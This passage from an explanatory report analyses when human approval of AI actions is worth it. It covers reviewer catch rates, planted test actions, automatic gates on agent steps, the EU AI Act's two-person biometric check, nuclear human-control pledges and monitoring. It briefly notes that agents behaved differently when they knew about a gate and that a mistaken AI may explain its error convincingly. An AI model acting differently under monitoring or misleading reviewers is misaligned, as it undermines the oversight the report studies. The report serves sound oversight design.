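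A small sample of refusals leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an auditor investigated 100 of them and found six harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, so the break-even R would be between about 7 and 44. Investigating all 525 is worth the effort if the decision is close.

The upper limit of the range depends on the actions the human approved. If an auditor checked 500 of the 9,475 approvals and found four harmful, the total number of harmful approvals could be from about 20 to 190. Even if the auditor knew that the human had stopped exactly 30 harmful actions, the catch rate could be from about 14% to 60%. Auditors can get a better estimate by checking more of the approvals that the AI rated as risky. They must then weight each harmful action they find by how likely it was to be selected, counting it as two if it had a 50% chance and as 100 if it had a 1% chance.

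The false-veto rate, f, is much easier to estimate, because nearly all the actions are good. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the human refuses 525 of the 10,000, f must be between 4.3% (if the human refused all the harmful actions) and 5.3% (if the human refused none of them).

To measure the catch rate directly, an organisation can plant actions it knows are harmful, with safeguards so that approving them has no effect. It should first run each one past the AI and use only those the AI approves. In Anthropic's study, only 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have qualified. If the human caught six of 20 planted actions, the true catch rate could be from 12% to 54%. If the human caught 30 of 100, the range would be about 21% to 40%.

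Planted actions also help to estimate the share of actions that are harmful. If the human catches 30% of the planted actions, and investigators find 30 real harmful actions among those the human refused, the AI probably approved about 100 harmful actions in total. This estimate is reliable only if the planted actions are as hard to recognise as the real harmful ones.

Planted harmful actions also have to be rare, because people catch more of them when they are common. If an organisation plants one for every 100 real actions, it needs 10,000 real actions to get 100 tests. Getting 100 tests for the grave class in the mixed stream would take a million actions in total.

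IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an AI and how long they take. Both numbers are useful warning signs, since someone who approves every payment within two seconds can't be reading the requests. But a reviewer could meet a target for refusals by refusing at random, so neither number can replace a test of which bad actions reviewers catch.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

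After 100 grave actions with no harm, the true share of harmful actions could still be anywhere from zero to about 3%. At R = 100, that range is too wide to rule out any of the three policies. The table gives the value of another 100 actions under each policy.

| True harmful share | AI alone | Human approval | No AI action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +90B | +88B | 0 |
| 1% | −1B | +24B | 0 |
| 3% | −203B | −118B | 0 |

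If the AI is much safer than it needs to be, requiring human approval loses only about 2B compared with letting the AI act alone. If 1% of the actions are harmful, approval gains 25B, and if 3% are, it saves 85B. Requiring approval is therefore a sensible start if the organisation is going to use the AI. Whether to use it depends on how seriously the organisation takes the possibility that 3% of the actions are harmful.

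Records of the AI's past actions can help decide which actions need approval, within limits. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic gates that score each step an agent takes and stop or refuse the riskiest ones. An existing record shows what would have happened up to the first step that a new gate would have blocked. But if the record includes only whether harm occurred, and not when, we can't tell whether the gate would have acted in time. Not knowing when harm occurred raised the upper limit on harm that the researchers could guarantee by up to 2.5 times.

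Old records are even less informative when an agent can try again after a refusal, because they don't show what it would have tried next. In a test environment, a log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two gates that allowed retries. The researchers then restarted the agent from the saved state at each point where a gate would have refused. This gave the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent, but the predictions were wrong when the agent knew about the gate.

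Their method assumes that a gate always gives the same response to the same input, but people don't always do this. To test a human veto on old records, an organisation would have to ask people to review the old proposals again, without telling them what happened.

### Delay, appeal or more evidence

A human who is suspicious of an action can delay it, ask a second reviewer or request evidence instead of refusing it. The next table compares these four responses for the 525 actions that the human in the running example would refuse. We assume that a delay exposes half of the harmful actions and loses 0.1B for each good one. We also assume that the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first, with independent errors, and that a request for evidence loses 0.2B per action, exposes 90% of the harmful actions and clears 95% of the good ones.

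| Response to a suspicious action | Value at R = 10 | Value at R = 20 | Value at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | −195B | +105B | +2,505B |
| Delay it | +101B | +251B | +1,451B |
| Ask a second reviewer | +65B | +155B | +875B |
| Ask for more evidence | +140B | +410B | +2,570B |

All three alternatives turn a loss into a gain at R = 10. At R = 100, delay and appeal release too many harmful actions, and only better evidence does as well as refusal. A weak reviewer may therefore be most useful for deciding which actions deserve a check that takes more work. The evidence should come from a source the AI doesn't control, such as a call to a supplier on a known phone number, because an AI that made a mistake may give a convincing explanation for it.

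Delay helps only if someone will learn something in the meantime, and an appeal only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes.

Claude Code combines these responses. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Two people for a biometric match

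The EU's AI Act requires two human approvals in one situation, when an organisation wants to act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must first confirm the match separately. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

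The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment postponed the rules for the category that includes biometric identification from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Two approvals make sense here because wanted people are rare, so most matches may be wrong. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people, correctly matches nine wanted people and wrongly matches 100 others. If a checker rejects 80% of false matches and 10% of correct ones, 20 false matches and about eight correct ones remain. A second checker whose errors are independent would reject another 16 false matches and, on average, 0.8 correct ones. The second check is worthwhile if the harm of stopping one wrong person is more than about a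 twentieth of the benefit of finding one wanted person. If the remaining 20 are close lookalikes and the second checker rejects only four of them, the harm must be more than about a fifth of the benefit.

The exception for police and border authorities is harder to defend with this arithmetic. They may gain more from a correct match, but a false one can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The best argument for an exception is that a second check might take so long that a dangerous person could escape.

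It may be hard to tell whether the checks work. The Act's recital 73, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, says the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging each person's verification could be enough. An inspector could tell from such a log that two people had confirmed a match, but not whether either would have rejected a false one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective". One practical test would be to plant false matches and count how many the checkers reject.

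For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people can override or stop the system, but not that they approve every decision.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

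The UN General Assembly later demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 44 abstentions and nine votes against, including those of the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The resolution covers far more than the decision to launch, so their votes don't imply that they would let an AI make that decision.

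Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

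These statements are meant to stop an AI from launching an attack alone. None describes conjunctive approval, in which a president would also need the AI's agreement to launch one. "Involved" could mean anything from carefully studying one target to quickly approving hundreds. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has urged both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means.

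Human approval alone would be a poor safeguard against a mistaken nuclear launch. If an AI wrongly proposed a launch to a human with a 30% catch rate, the launch would have a 70% chance of going ahead. At such high stakes, the earlier calculations favour never letting an AI propose a launch.

### When either party should be able to act

A veto is the wrong rule when failing to act is the worse mistake. With automatic emergency braking, either the driver or the car can start braking. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies the car would brake in 80% and the driver in 70%, and that their failures are independent. Over the same period, the car would brake needlessly 500 times and the driver 300 times, never at the same moment.

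| Who can start braking | Emergencies in which the car brakes | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 560 | 0 |
| Driver alone | 700 | 300 |
| Either one | 940 | 800 |

Letting either the driver or the automatic system brake is the best rule as long as the harm of needless braking is less than about half the benefit of braking in an emergency. Requiring both to agree would be worse than having no automatic system if the driver's needless braking does little harm.

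Letting either the driver or the car start braking follows the same principle as a veto, because both must in effect agree to keep driving. Either party can choose the option that does less damage when chosen by mistake. That option is usually to wait when the action is a payment, and to brake when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. When both options could be disastrous, as with shutting down a power station's cooling pump or leaving it running, letting either party choose one of them alone is unsafe without an estimate of both risks.

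There may also be no time to ask for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the person needs longer, nobody can approve each action, so we must either let the software act without approval or not automate the task.

### Watching the system instead of each decision

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human approval is least reliable in combat, where the stakes are highest. He gives the example of soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives and might judge a particular van by its route or timing. Santoro says designers can build those clues into the software if they are reliable, and that a frightened, tired person shouldn't rely on them if they aren't.

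He wants commanders to decide in advance how many missed threats they would accept to avoid killing civilians, and to build that balance into the system. During operations, people would watch for signs that the system was failing, such as a change in the kinds of targets it chose, instead of second-guessing each decision.

Even a weak judge can do this kind of monitoring well. Suppose the human in the running example gives an opinion on 2,000 of the AI's approvals but blocks none of them. The human would normally object to about 105. If a fault raised the harmful share from 1% to 10%, they would object to about 150. Chance usually changes the total by only about ten, so the increase would be a clear warning.

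But about 200 harmful actions would go ahead while the human reviewed those 2,000. The loss would be 400B at R = 2 and 20,000B at R = 100. Monitoring therefore works best when mistakes are frequent and small enough to survive. It can't prevent a one-off disaster, because there may be no pattern to notice until the damage is done.

Santoro's argument also depends on the human being under extreme time pressure and knowing no more than the system. A manager who has an hour to approve a payment and knows the supplier just went out of business is in a much better position to judge. The essay includes no measurements of how well soldiers or monitors perform, so it gives a reason to test human approval in combat but doesn't prove that approval fails there.

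Another reason to have a person approve an attack is to make someone clearly responsible for it. Santoro replies that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and that courts could apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy and test AI weapons. US policy is compatible with his approach. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every attack.
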